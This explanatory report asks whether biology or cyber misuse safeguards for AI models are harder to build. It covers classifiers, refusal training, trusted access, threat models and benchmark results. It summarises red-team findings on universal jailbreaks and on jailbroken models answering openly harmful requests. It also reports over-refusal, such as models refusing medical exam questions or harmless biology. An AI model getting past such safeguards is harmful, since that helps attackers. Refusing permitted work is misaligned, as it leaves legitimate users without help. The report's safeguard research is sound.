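# Are biological or cyber misuse safeguards harder to build for AI models?

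## How developers try to stop misuse of AI models

Misuse safeguards are measures that AI developers put on or around a model to stop users from getting help with serious harm. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Both companies now restrict some of what their strongest models can do, particularly in biology and cybersecurity, because they fear that people could use them to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems.

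Dual use complicates safeguards in both biology and cybersecurity, because the same knowledge or skill can serve legitimate and harmful ends. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a catalog of safeguards from an industry body of leading developers, cites knowledge about pathogens and their genetic sequences, which helps researchers develop vaccines but could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen worse. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) cites the search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that a defender can repair but that an attacker who finds them first can use to break in.

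Some developers try to keep such knowledge out of the model altogether by filtering the training data. But it is hard to remove everything dangerous without also removing what makes the model useful to biologists, and the Frontier Model Forum also warns that a model may piece together a dangerous capability from harmless material. So developers rely mostly on safeguards that deal with requests as they arrive.

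### Drawing the line

Every such safeguard has a decision boundary, the line between what it blocks and what it allows. In biology, a developer might allow an explanation of how a flu vaccine works but block a laboratory protocol for altering the flu virus. Anthropic's Claude Fable models have a similar boundary for cybersecurity. Any user may ask Claude Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. Its successor, Fable 5.2, blocks requests to write an exploit, which is code that uses a vulnerability to break into a system, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

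Developers often build in a safety margin by deliberately blocking some legitimate or low-risk requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. As a result, a model may refuse to tell a toxicologist how the liver breaks down a common painkiller, or to help a security tester probe a client's website with the client's permission.

A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks. For example, a safeguard might block a baker who asks why salt kills yeast, or a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for "uses the classifier is not intended to block", so it would not count the requests from the toxicologist and the tester as false positives.

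The opposite error is a false negative, or miss, in which the safeguard allows a harmful request. Suppose a school's AI tutor must never do students' homework for them. If it writes a biology essay on photosynthesis or a sorting program for the computing class, that is a miss. A method of getting past the tutor's safeguards is called a jailbreak. If it yields only the photosynthesis essay, it is an ordinary jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful requests in a domain, so here it would produce essays on nearly every topic in the biology syllabus, or programs for nearly every assignment in the computing course.

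Developers often adjust how strict their safeguards are, trading false alarms against missed misuse. Anthropic released the first Fable model in June 2026 with conservatively tuned safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) said these would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

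### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a graduate student asks a model why her virus cultures keep dying. Several safeguards affect the answer she gets. They do not all run in a fixed order, but the model itself is the simplest place to start.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good behavior, including refusals and answers that are helpful yet harmless. People or other AI systems then compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model toward the preferred ones. The trained model sees the whole conversation, so it can answer a student's general question and decline a dangerous follow-up. Refusal training also adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, because the developer pays for it during training. Its weakness, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that it changes surface behavior but leaves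 the underlying capability in place. A jailbreak can bring that capability back out, as can further training by someone able to retrain the model.

The next layer is the classifier, a separate system that checks the user's request, the model's reasoning or its answer and determines whether to block it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes classifiers that are themselves language models and monitor inputs and outputs in real time. Such a classifier typically estimates the probability that the content is harmful, and the developer sets the threshold at which it intervenes. Blocking a request before the model produces anything prevents all of the harm, but innocent wording can hide a harmful purpose. Checking the answer shows what the user would actually receive. The reasoning, which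 many current models write out before they answer, may reveal a harmful purpose that is not clear from either the request or the answer.

When the classifiers for Fable 5.2 block a request, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security, with Claude Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 handling biology. Developers can also add instructions to the conversation that steer the model toward a safer reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) includes this among several measures.

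Classifiers require more computing power than refusal training does. They run on every exchange, including harmless ones, and delay the answer. Anthropic says its classifiers process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). To reduce this load, it made the classifiers it deployed in 2025 smaller than the ones it had earlier offered to outside testers, and it warned that they might be less robust as a result. Monitoring a model's reasoning and actions takes no less computing power. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all the work in which its GPT-6 Astra model uses tools for outside customers, although that monitoring is meant to detect misbehavior by the model, not the user.

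Developers can also use a probe, which takes less computation than a large classifier. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called internal activations, that carry information about what the text concerns. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers to recognize, for instance, that an exchange has turned to weapons. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little work, so a developer can run one on every exchange and use the large classifier only on those that score high. However, a probe gives a score with no explanation, and developers have to train a new one for each new model.

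All of this happens within seconds, but developers also review traffic later, more slowly and across more messages. Anthropic runs larger classifiers over stored traffic, where nobody is waiting for a reply, to look for jailbreaks that the real-time checks missed. It also uses hierarchical summarization, which summarizes single interactions and then examines the summaries for a whole account. This can reveal a pattern that no single message would. For example, a hundred questions from one account, each a further step toward a weapon, would be suspicious even if each one looked as unremarkable as the student's question about dying cultures. Later review reduces users' privacy, and reviewers can find it hard to tell a persistent attacker from a persistent researcher. The review also happens after the user already has the answers.

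If a review finds misuse, the developer may warn the user or, in severe cases, ban them. A ban cuts off any further help a project needs, but it can't undo help already given, and it works only as long as the person can't open another account. Anthropic therefore also tries to block fraudulent sign-ups.

Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that Anthropic sells in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards in both domains and is open to everyone. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organizations with a beneficial purpose in security or biomedical research can apply to use it. The student's university might apply on her behalf. Vetting takes time, shuts out some people with honest reasons for wanting access, and creates a group of accounts worth stealing.

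Developers stack these layers because they expect each of them to fail sometimes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says of the company's safety work in general that if one layer fails, others should prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. The stack helps only if the layers do not all fail on the same request. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (late 2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio examined versions of OpenAI's newest flagship model with different safeguards switched on. An early version without the outside classifiers rarely refused requests from a test set on evading screening, but the versions with full safeguards refused them throughout, so a customer would not have noticed that refusal training had slipped. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set even without the classifiers.

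### The two threats

Developers build safeguards against a threat model, an account of who might misuse the system and how. For biology, the most detailed public one comes from Anthropic. It focuses on a person or small group with a basic background in science or engineering who wants to obtain, produce or deploy a weapon but lacks the expertise. Anthropic estimates that such a person would need substantial guidance on what to do next and why the last attempt failed, requiring dozens of queries over weeks if not months. The company therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, since one leaked answer is of limited use to someone who needs dozens. It acknowledges some doubt about this, because a novice might get a good plan from a short exchange and carry it out alone, and it claims less protection against threats of that kind.

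A cooperative model can advise a would-be biological attacker at each stage, but the attacker must still obtain materials and equipment, make the procedure work by hand, and release the result.

Developers are concerned about misuse by scientists as well as novices. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Scientists have less to learn than novices, and their questions look more like ordinary research.

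Cyber threats come from a wider range of attackers. The Frontier Model Forum describes attackers from novices up to advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced, highly skilled groups often tied to states. Developers mostly set the thresholds in their safety frameworks by how much a model helps people with limited skill. The Forum acknowledges that frameworks generally leave out advanced persistent threats, even though these groups may be capable of the greatest harm.

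People planning a cyberattack would ask a model for help with each stage of the attack: finding a vulnerability, writing the exploit, building malicious software, and moving through a network undetected. The most valuable find at the first stage is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not repaired. The attacker must still choose a target and supply the tools and access that the operation needs. What else the attacker must do depends on the model. Someone who receives only advice or code has to run the attack personally, but most frameworks now also include a threshold for models that can carry out an attack from start to finish without human involvement. Biology has no exact equivalent, because a biological attack also requires physical work.

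Biological and cyber misuse may also differ in whether the main danger is one attack or many. The biological threat model centers on a single successful project. In cybersecurity, the Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether to worry more about a single large attack or about many newly capable novices who together overwhelm defenders.

### Why both domains matter now

Developers grade their models by how dangerous their capabilities would be in the wrong hands, and models have reached grades that call for strong safeguards in both domains. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a Critical model as one that, with suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without a human directing each step.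 GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17, are also rated Critical for cybersecurity and one level lower, High, for biological and chemical capabilities, according to the system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Anthropic uses a different scale for chemical and biological risk. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats that model as CB-1 and not CB-2. The stronger Mythos 5.2, from November, did not reach CB-2 either. According to passages reproduced in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, scientists in the company's tests drafted research reports with the model's help, and graders have yet to give any such report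 more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

These grades measure how much a model could help an attacker, not how hard that help is to prevent. They do show how fast the need for safeguards has grown, most visibly in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model, tested without the public version's cyber guardrails, succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest run cost about $50. The change in biology has been less dramatic, with SecureBio finding mixed results for the same model and no distinct jump. OpenAI has still begun to prepare for a model that reaches Critical in biology as well, and is developing four scenarios to base the safeguards on.

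## What "harder" means and what practitioners have claimed

Developers can struggle with a safeguard in at least five ways. They may not agree on what it should block, or may fail to build something that recognizes those requests. Attackers may get past it. It may block too many people with legitimate reasons for asking. And the developers may have no way to show that it works. Someone who calls biology or cyber safeguards "harder" usually means one or two of these difficulties, and which safeguards are harder can depend on which difficulties they mean.

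### Five kinds of difficulty

Someone has to specify what a classifier should block before it can be trained. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology topics into three sets by risk, and Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Writing such lists takes both technical knowledge and a decision about how much risk to accept. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to routine and hazardous biology tasks, describes the acceptable level as "a sliding scale set by human values and governance norms".

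Developers set that level differently. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled that when his team reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak, the developer said it was not on the roadmap. Another developer gave the same kind of output top priority.

Recognizing a harmful request is a separate task, because a clear rule can still be hard to apply. Suppose a developer lets its model help people break into a network only if the owner has agreed. The request looks the same whether or not the owner has agreed. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that this problem is general, because the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on who wrote them and why, and AI safety systems currently lack that information. In biology,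 the danger may also lie in an attached file. According to *BioSecBench-Refusal*, refusals depend on the wording of a request, so a model may refuse a task because of an alarming keyword and accept one with a hazard hidden in a protein structure.

A safeguard that recognizes harmful requests may still fail against someone trying to get past it. Gleave's team tested models with questions that stated a wish to kill people and questions that asked only for the technical knowledge. Without a jailbreak, the models refused essentially all of the questions that stated a wish to kill, so they could recognize the harmful intent. With a jailbreak, the team got answers to those questions almost as easily as to the others.

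A safeguard's mistakes, and often its caution, make a model less useful to legitimate users. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the first Fable model refused the kind of anatomy, physiology and pharmacology questions that appear in medical school exams. The model also refused to diagnose inherited metabolic diseases from routine lists of symptoms. The study could not establish whether Anthropic's biology classifier was responsible, but these questions looked nothing like the dual-use requests that Anthropic had said the classifier was for.

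Developers also need evidence that a safeguard works, and a count of refusals is poor evidence because a model can respond without helping an attacker. For example, some models now answer a question about building explosives with safety advice and a list of licensed pyrotechnicians. FAR.AI therefore counts an attack as successful only if the model complies, addresses what the attacker wanted, and covers enough points on a checklist written for that question.

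Testers find it harder to establish whether a model's answer would work in practice in biology than in cyber. They can check an exploit by running it against a practice network. Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that "you can't test biology end to end", because nobody can run a test in which someone builds a bioweapon.

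The more harm one miss could cause, the lower a safeguard's miss rate has to be. Suppose attackers send N harmful requests a year, the safeguard misses a share m of them, and each miss does H harm on average. The expected harm per year is N × m × H, so keeping it below a limit L requires a miss rate below L ÷ (N × H). If one miss in biology did a thousand times as much harm as one in cybersecurity, and attackers made the same number of attempts in both, the biology safeguard would need a miss rate a thousand times lower. But the number of attempts may differ, and if attackers sent a thousand times as many harmful cyber requests, the two safeguards would need the same miss rate.

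OpenAI has set a very high standard for safeguards in biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company needed "near perfection" and that neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000" would be good enough. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* also rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding what level of safeguards is sufficient.

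In cybersecurity, a given safeguard failure can become less harmful as defenders catch up. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score zero on Anthropic's proposed severity scale because every scanner detects the flaw.

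### A model that refuses all biology

If a model refused every question about biology, even harmless ones, its developer could state the rule in one sentence. Recognizing the requests it covers would be fairly easy, because the safeguard would have to identify only the subject of a request and not its purpose. Attackers would find the model hard to beat, and posing as vaccine researchers wouldn't help them, since it would refuse vaccine researchers too. Testers could check it by asking biology questions and counting the answers, without knowing which answers were dangerous. The safeguard's only failure would be that it refused every legitimate biology question.

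The refusal would still have to withstand jailbreak attempts. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* considered having models always refuse tasks in dangerous domains, but warned that this might be technically difficult because people could jailbreak the language models available at the time into doing almost anything.

Of the models developers have sold, Fable 5 comes closest to the imaginary one. The Irish Times reported that it routes "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to an older model. When Gleave asked it how sake is fermented, it treated even that as a biology question and routed it to the older model. His team found no universal jailbreak for biology in Fable 5, and he thinks such a wide margin makes a model fairly robust. But the team found none for cybersecurity either, so the result doesn't show how much the margin helped.

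A model that refuses all cybersecurity requests would be easier to get around than one that refuses all biology, because an attacker could ask for the parts of an attack tool as if they were parts of a normal program. To be as hard to get around, it would also have to refuse a good deal of ordinary programming, which far more customers would notice. Cyber safeguards therefore look harder to build when judged by the burden on legitimate users.

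Biological safeguards may look harder to build when the developer has to show that they work. A developer who wants to answer harmless biology questions instead of banning them all has to know which answers would help someone build a weapon, and cannot test this by having someone build one. Any fair comparison of biological and cyber safeguards has to hold something fixed, such as the share of legitimate requests they block, and then check which safeguards miss more harmful requests.

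### The case that cyber is harder

Gleave makes the most direct comparison of the two domains. He was answering an interviewer's questions, not setting out a proof, but his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Biology requests fall into fairly clear tiers, from schoolbook knowledge to help that nobody should get.
2. Developers earn relatively little from biology, so they can afford a wide safety margin around the dangerous tiers.
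3. Attack code closely resembles the ordinary code that earns developers much of their revenue.
4. Developers therefore cannot afford such a wide margin in cybersecurity and have to draw a more precise boundary.
5. A precise boundary is harder to build than a wide one, so cyber safeguards are harder to build.

Gleave illustrated the tiers with three examples on The Cognitive Revolution. Anyone may ask how to grow things in a petri dish. Only trusted users should learn how to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, because that knowledge could help someone develop better antibiotics or a more dangerous pathogen. Nobody should get help turning anthrax into an aerosol. OpenAI has used a similar traffic-light system, in which red covers direct requests for help with bioweapons, according to *Risky Business* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats.

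However, Gleave used the tiers to explain why some models resist misuse better in biology than in chemistry. He pointed out that international conventions openly list the chemical weapons agents, so the sensitive knowledge is how to manufacture them, and manufacturing is much more dual use. He did not say that cybersecurity lacks clear tiers. Anthropic's four categories suggest that a developer can define them for cybersecurity too, although the company says that in its high-risk category only context separates a legitimate request from a harmful one.

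Gleave argued that a wide margin is harder to use for cyber because attack code resembles ordinary code. Developers make money from coding agents, which write and run software largely on their own, and he said that many legitimate uses of these agents "look very similar" to offensive ones. The episode's show notes give the example that writing a rootkit, a malicious program that hides deep inside an operating system, is not that different from writing a driver, a normal program that lets the operating system control hardware. The notes also say that a wide margin "cannot work" for cyber, which is a stronger claim than Gleave's own statement that it was "a lot harder".

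Anthropic's practice fits Gleave's milder wording. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger cyber safety margin than earlier models and blocks a large fraction of even low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. So a developer can run a wide margin in cybersecurity, but this one mainly affects security work. Anthropic intends to leave alone debugging, secure coding and general administration, which are what most programmers need. How much trouble the resemblance causes therefore depends on what help attackers need. A margin around security work will miss attackers who can assemble an attack from requests for ordinary code. It can catch those who need help that normally only security specialists ask for, without driving away many of the developer's customers.

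Whether developers can afford a wide margin in biology depends on the market. Gleave expects them to keep a wide margin around areas with little economic value and to serve the few people who need those areas through trusted access. But these companies also hope their models will speed up drug discovery, and the more they succeed, the more revenue a wide margin will cost them. Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks early on, which suggests that the margin was already expensive. A large biology business would undermine the economic part of Gleave's argument, though attack code would still look just as much like ordinary code.

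Some statements by developers seem to support Gleave. Anthropic calls areas such as cybersecurity "particularly challenging for AI safeguards" because they are often dual use, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* calls cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use". But neither statement compares cyber with biology, where dual use is also a problem.

### The case that biology is harder

No practitioner appears to have argued outright, in public, that biology safeguards are harder to build than cyber ones. The case has to be assembled from claims about its parts, made by people who might not accept the conclusion:

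1. Biological danger is harder to observe and measure than cyber danger.
2. Biology is thoroughly dual use, so its decision boundary is not clean either.
3. Fewer people can judge whether a biology request is dangerous.
4. One miss in biology could do more harm, so the safeguards have to meet a higher standard.
5. Biology safeguards are therefore harder to build.

In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio considers biological capability risk "harder to observe, measure, and understand than cyber risk". Because a biological attack also requires physical work, SecureBio expects the danger to grow gradually as models give more useful help, without a single clear threshold. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws pushed AI cyber risk to the top of the US policy agenda, and the essay warns of a similar shock in biology.

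Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, made the same contrast to The Irish Times. He said a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, while detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments" (laboratory work with physical samples). Safeguards can make measurement harder still. On SecureBio's index of biological capability, which combines several tests, some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family because they refuse the risky tasks. A low score may therefore reflect a good safeguard rather than a lack of knowledge.

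Both SecureBio and Götting were discussing how dangerous a model is, not how hard it is to block misuse. The argument must also assume that a developer who cannot tell which help matters cannot say precisely what to block, or show that whatever got through was harmless. That is plausible, but a developer can avoid much of the problem by blocking more than necessary, as the model that refuses all biology does. Poor measurement causes much less trouble for a wide boundary than for a precise one, and Gleave thinks developers can accept a wide boundary in biology.

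Measurement is also an unsolved problem in cybersecurity. According to SecureBio, after Anthropic released Fable to the public, US officials feared that people could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. When the model returned, Anthropic proposed a scale for grading cyber jailbreaks and acknowledged that there was no agreed way to describe their severity.

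Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, told The Irish Times that most of what happens in chemistry and biology is "very dual use". She and Gleave may be considering different requests, which would explain why her view seems to contradict Gleave's clear tiers. Petri dishes and anthrax aerosols are at the extremes of those tiers, but Gleave's middle example, antibiotic resistance, is the sort of thing Bloxwich describes.

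*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence from that middle ground. It tested a biosecurity classifier on proteins, and one false positive was a tick saliva protein that stops platelets from clumping and is useful in anticoagulant research. The paper attributes both the false positives and the misses to the same dual-use ambiguity. This is good reason to doubt that the boundary between harmful and legitimate work is clear in biology. It does not show that the boundary is less clear than in cybersecurity, and Bloxwich did not compare the two.

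Biology may also be developing the problem that Gleave sees in cybersecurity. Developers of AI models that specialize in biological data can filter dangerous material out of the training data. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, warns that coding agents can recover some of the filtered capabilities by training such a model further. A person who wanted this would ask for help with machine-learning code and might barely mention biology, so a safeguard with a wide margin around biology questions could easily miss the request.

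The claim that fewer people can judge biology requests has less support, some of which comes from Gleave. He told The Cognitive Revolution that what counts as offensive or defensive in cybersecurity is mostly public knowledge, so he would be fairly comfortable publishing much of a dataset of requests that models should refuse. He would be more careful in biology, where knowing what is dangerous can be a large part of what an attacker needs. An expert may have worked out why inserting a particular gene variant into a bacterium would be hazardous, and a published list of forbidden questions would reveal that to attackers. Developers could still share such lists privately, as he recommends, but independent researchers would have less to work with, and fewer outsiders could check whether a developer's model was refusing the right requests.

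On the harm from a single miss, SecureBio notes that biological threats can replicate themselves and tend to favor the attacker. Gleave adds that people can rewrite vulnerable software but cannot rewrite the human genome to resist viruses. Both points support a stricter standard for biology. However, that standard applies to the whole weapons project, which Anthropic estimates would take many answers, as does OpenAI, according to NTI. OpenAI therefore focused on detecting prolonged misuse and on the steps where AI help would be most dangerous, rather than trying to block every risky question. If an attacker has to get past the safeguards repeatedly, the developer can tolerate a higher miss rate on each request. A universal jailbreak removes much of that tolerance because the same method keeps working.

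### The case that biology had a head start

So far both cases have located the difficulty in the domains themselves. It may owe more to the order in which developers did the work:

1. Developers concentrated on biology safeguards first.
2. Safeguards need about a year of development and outside testing before they become reasonably robust.
3. Cyber safeguards have had less time.
4. Their weaknesses may therefore come from a late start, and should shrink.

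Gleave is also the main source for this explanation, which he considers compatible with his argument about clear tiers and wide margins. He told The Cognitive Revolution that developers started with biology and that many of their voluntary commitments focused on it. In his experience, a developer has to start work on a safeguard about a year before a public model needs it. He said all the developers were now trying to reach the same point in cybersecurity, with the US government watching closely, but that testers were still finding major jailbreaks.

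OpenAI introduced safeguards for High capability in biology before it did so in cybersecurity. It treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology, with the safeguards that this rating requires, but rated it below High in cybersecurity (*GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*). The first model it treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialized coding model launched on February 5, 2026 (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). By then, biology safeguards were routine across the GPT-5 family. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, followed a month later (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

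Dangerous capabilities seem to have arrived in the opposite order. The first real alarm was over Mythos's cybersecurity capabilities, while SecureBio still describes the biological equivalent as something to prepare for. Developers therefore had time to build biology safeguards before the danger arrived, but much less time to build cybersecurity safeguards. Work on biology safeguards may also benefit from the experience with cybersecurity. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the industry had "the benefit of seeing the window turn on for cyber" and that the sciences would also need trusted access.

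Tests on other kinds of weapon offer some support for the head start. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the FAR.AI study that Gleave was discussing, compared xAI's Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. With expert guidance, the team found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. The numbers for chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cybersecurity stayed about the same or rose. A developer can evidently strengthen safeguards in one domain without doing much to improve them in others.

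Lost revenue is a poor explanation for that pattern. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, remarked that the chemistry questions safeguards might block can hardly bring in much money, yet the safeguards on Grok and Google's Gemini were far weaker in chemistry than in biology. Gleave guessed that developers had never made safeguards against chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons a top priority. He also thought that chemistry was harder to separate into clear tiers, but he did not accept this as a full excuse, because in half of the test questions the user openly stated a wish to hurt people.

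Results from the leading models suggest that a developer can close the gap, at least in resistance to attack. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in either domain for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its announcement of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attributes the most robust safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. But the leaderboard ranks models by how well they resist jailbreaks and doesn't count the legitimate requests they block. A developer can catch up on robustness by turning away more security professionals, and Fable 5 had its enlarged cyber margin when FAR.AI tested it.

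Gleave's estimate of a year is rough, and developers did not all start at once. If the year is counted from OpenAI's first launch of a model rated High for cyber, it would end in February 2027. If, by then, developers can match the robustness of biology safeguards only by refusing more legitimate security work and ordinary programming, a late start will no longer be enough to explain the difference.

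## Telling harmful requests from legitimate ones

Gleave argues that cyber safeguards are harder to build, starting from the claim that biology requests fall into fairly clear tiers. If he is right, experts should be able to sort biology requests into these tiers, and a classifier should be able to learn the tiers from the wording of requests. Both tasks should be harder in cybersecurity. Two published schemes, BioTIER's three sets for biology and Anthropic's four categories for cybersecurity, offer a way to check this.

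### Three sets for biology

Marshall and colleagues built BioTIER to test whether models refuse dangerous biology questions without also refusing harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs in fields such as virology and biosecurity wrote its 542 questions by hand. Each question went through three rounds of expert review and stayed in only if the reviewers agreed on it.

The most dangerous set, Catastrophe Avoidance, has 249 questions on 17 topics, including the large-scale production of pathogens and ways around the checks on DNA orders. The team wants models to refuse these questions from everyone except a few vetted safety testers.

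Biomedical DURC has 149 questions, which models should answer only for verified scientists. DURC stands for dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse to do serious harm. In one question, a biosafety committee has flagged a researcher's proposal to design a vaccine against the 1918 flu virus, and the researcher asks for help rewriting it.

Related Biology has 144 questions that models should answer for anyone. Of these, 84 are about plainly harmless subjects such as stem cells, and 60 are deliberately close to dangerous ones. For example, a model should explain how to tell whether a person's antibodies came from a vaccine or an infection.

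The specialists varied the wording so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words. Some of the dangerous questions name no pathogen, and some of the harmless ones are about the history of biological weapons.

Between April and July 2026, the team asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times, with no earlier conversation and no jailbreak. Three other language models then voted on whether each reply contained the requested information, so a reply that gave a warning and then the information counted as an answer.

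Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of questions from the two restricted sets, 96.4%. GPT-5 refused 73.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest share, 5.6%. Most models answered more than 98% of the Related Biology questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%.

The gap between Sonnet and DeepSeek probably has more to do with their developers' priorities than with biology. A developer who makes little effort to block dangerous questions will miss most of them, however clear the line between dangerous and harmless is. The mistakes of cautious models are better evidence of how clear that line is. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of the 60 harmless questions that come close to dangerous subjects (38%), but only 10 of the other 84 (12%). SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes such refusals to misjudgments of borderline questions, and suggests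 that defining the line better would reduce them.

One result suggests that harmful biology requests can be separated fairly cleanly from legitimate ones. When Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in May, it refused 45.5% of the restricted questions. In July it refused 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter outside the model. Its answers to the harmless questions barely changed.

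The harmless questions in BioTIER tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the restricted ones, which more often ask for practical help. A safeguard could tell many of them apart by style, without detecting what makes a question dangerous. This approach would work less well on questions from a graduate student who needs detailed practical help with a harmless experiment.

Most of the 52 models also answered all 12 questions on one topic in the most dangerous set. Even Claude Opus 4.8, which refused about 95% of restricted questions overall, usually answered ten of them. The team has not disclosed the topic, but its reviewers had agreed that these questions were among the most dangerous. Either the safeguards failed on this topic or the developers had a different standard for what to refuse.

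The scores don't measure whether models can distinguish between the two restricted sets. BioTIER counts a refusal as correct for both, because a member of the public should not get answers to either. The distinction matters only when a model has evidence that the user is a verified scientist, and this test gave the models no information about the user.

### Four categories for cybersecurity

Anthropic published its cybersecurity categories after it restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026. They describe what the company wants the model's classifiers to block:

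- **Prohibited use** includes ransomware and other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems, and hiding from security software.
- **High-risk dual use** includes writing exploits and penetration testing, in which someone breaks into a system to find its weaknesses before an attacker does.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.
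- **Benign use** includes secure coding, repairing known flaws, and taking apart malicious software to see how it works.

Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block everything in the first two categories and nothing in the last. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests as a safety margin. The two schemes line up roughly as follows:

| Who should get help | Biology (BioTIER) | Cybersecurity (Anthropic) |
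|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | Catastrophe Avoidance, such as producing pathogens on a large scale | Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware |
| Vetted users | Biomedical DURC, such as engineering viruses for research | High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing |
| Everyone, though the subject is close to the line | The 60 Related Biology questions near dangerous subjects, such as how viruses evolve | Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems |
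| Everyone | The other Related Biology questions, such as how stem cells develop | Benign use, such as debugging |

The top rows are less alike than they look. Anthropic considers every security capability dual use to some degree, and it concedes that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits. A bank's security team might copy dummy customer records from its own network to test whether the alarms go off. Anthropic still prohibits such activities, and accepts that the bank will lose out, because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders or because the potential harm is so high.

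Marshall and colleagues expect much less loss from blocking their top set. They describe it as a tiny proportion of biomedical knowledge and recommend that developers remove it from training data. Developers could not sensibly do the same for everything in Anthropic's prohibited category, because a model has to know how malicious software works to help a defender analyze it.

A cybersecurity request can also change category while its wording stays the same. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't, and classes searches for them as high-risk. It classes searches for vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find as low-risk. If a competitor releases a better model, some high-risk searches become low-risk. The reasoning is that attackers could use the other model, so blocking Fable 5 would mainly hold back defenders.

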